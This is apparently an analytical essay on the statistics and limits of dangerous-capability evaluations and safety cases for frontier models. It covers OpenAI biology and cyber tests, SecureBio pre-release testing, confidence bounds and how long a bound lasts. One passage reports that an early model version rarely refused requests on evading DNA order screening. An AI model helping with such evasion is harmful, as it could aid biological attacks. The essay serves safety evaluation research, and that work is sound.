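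All 1,100 predictions in the first row concern the same kind of virus shell, so they provide less evidence about biological design in general than 1,100 separate design problems would. For a claim that broad, the four tests are closer to four cases. If they were a random sample of such problems, four failures would leave an upper bound of 53% on the success rate, the same as for the four reverse-engineering challenges.

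OpenAI writes that the thresholds are difficult to set and that it expects to change them. For three of the tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It describes the protein test as a proxy on which low performance "may indicate" limited Critical capabilities, which is a claim that test performance and those capabilities are correlated. Nobody has shown that a model must be able to predict this protein's behaviour before it can help design a dangerous virus.

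One test that OpenAI has since retired shows that a score of zero can be misleading. The model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. One of the five always did, but the model wasn't told this. Astra scored 0.0%, the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%, and picking one candidate at random would have scored about 20%. Astra's score therefore probably reflects how it approached the question more than how much biology it knew.

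Astra reaches the lower level, High. It scored 48% on a 156-question test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, above the threshold of 36.4%. That threshold was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs, so it depends mostly on the two or three best scorers. The small number of experts matters little here, because Astra passed the threshold by a wide margin and the conclusion is that the model is capable. It would matter a lot if a developer wanted to conclude that a model scoring 34% was below High.

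The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived less than eleven weeks later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. For AI self-improvement, it rated Astra High and Sol below High.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of some new biology tests. One asks the model to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. With so few experiments, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Another asks the model to invent new methods in computational biology, because scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is "hard to anticipate". This is a rare attempt to test for threats that nobody has listed. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

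Outside evaluators had little time to widen the coverage. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it received the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It got updated launch candidates on 6 November, and its final report was due a week later. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability and no clear jump, a comparison that is easier to support than a claim that the model is safe.

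If a safety case relies on safeguards, the coverage problem applies to the tests of those safeguards. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test on evading DNA order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Evaluators still have to infer from that sample whether the new version would refuse other dangerous requests.

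The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no minimum number of tasks and leaves the sample size to companies. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to identify serious risks, run state-of-the-art evaluations for them, include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected abilities, and allow a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation. These commitments address most of the steps in an inability argument, but a regulator would still have to judge case by case whether the coverage was good enough.

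### How long a bound lasts

A bound applies only to the model version tested and the way it was tested. In April 2026, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed one of AISI's two simulated networks. AISI later reported that a newer version was the first model to complete both. A safety case based on the earlier version's failure on the other network would not have held for the newer version, even though the model's name had not changed.

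Zero Energy is a sharper example. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra completed eleven runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The rule for a record with no successes also applies to a record with no failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its runs on this network, so we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate there is at least 76%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which raises the lower bound to 78%.

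Suppose OpenAI had used Zero Energy in a safety case for Sol. Experts designed the test and planted no weaknesses in it, so it would have been fairly good by the standards of the 2024 template. The conclusion that Sol could not break into this network in the tested set-up might still be true today. But that conclusion would not have shown how close Sol was to succeeding, so it could not have justified a safety margin that covered the next model.

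Tests that a model sometimes passes are more useful for this purpose. On CyScenarioBench, where models have to carry out a whole attack, Irregular found that the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who had seen Sol's result would have had some warning. METR had wanted a continuous score for the same reason, so that developers could see how close they were to a threshold before they crossed it.

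A developer can also write an expiry condition into the safety case. Goemans and colleagues' plan for revising the case covers changes in the threat landscape, and it could also require new tests for each new model version, large increase in computing budget and major improvement in scaffolds. Defenders of real networks have no such control over the timing. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.
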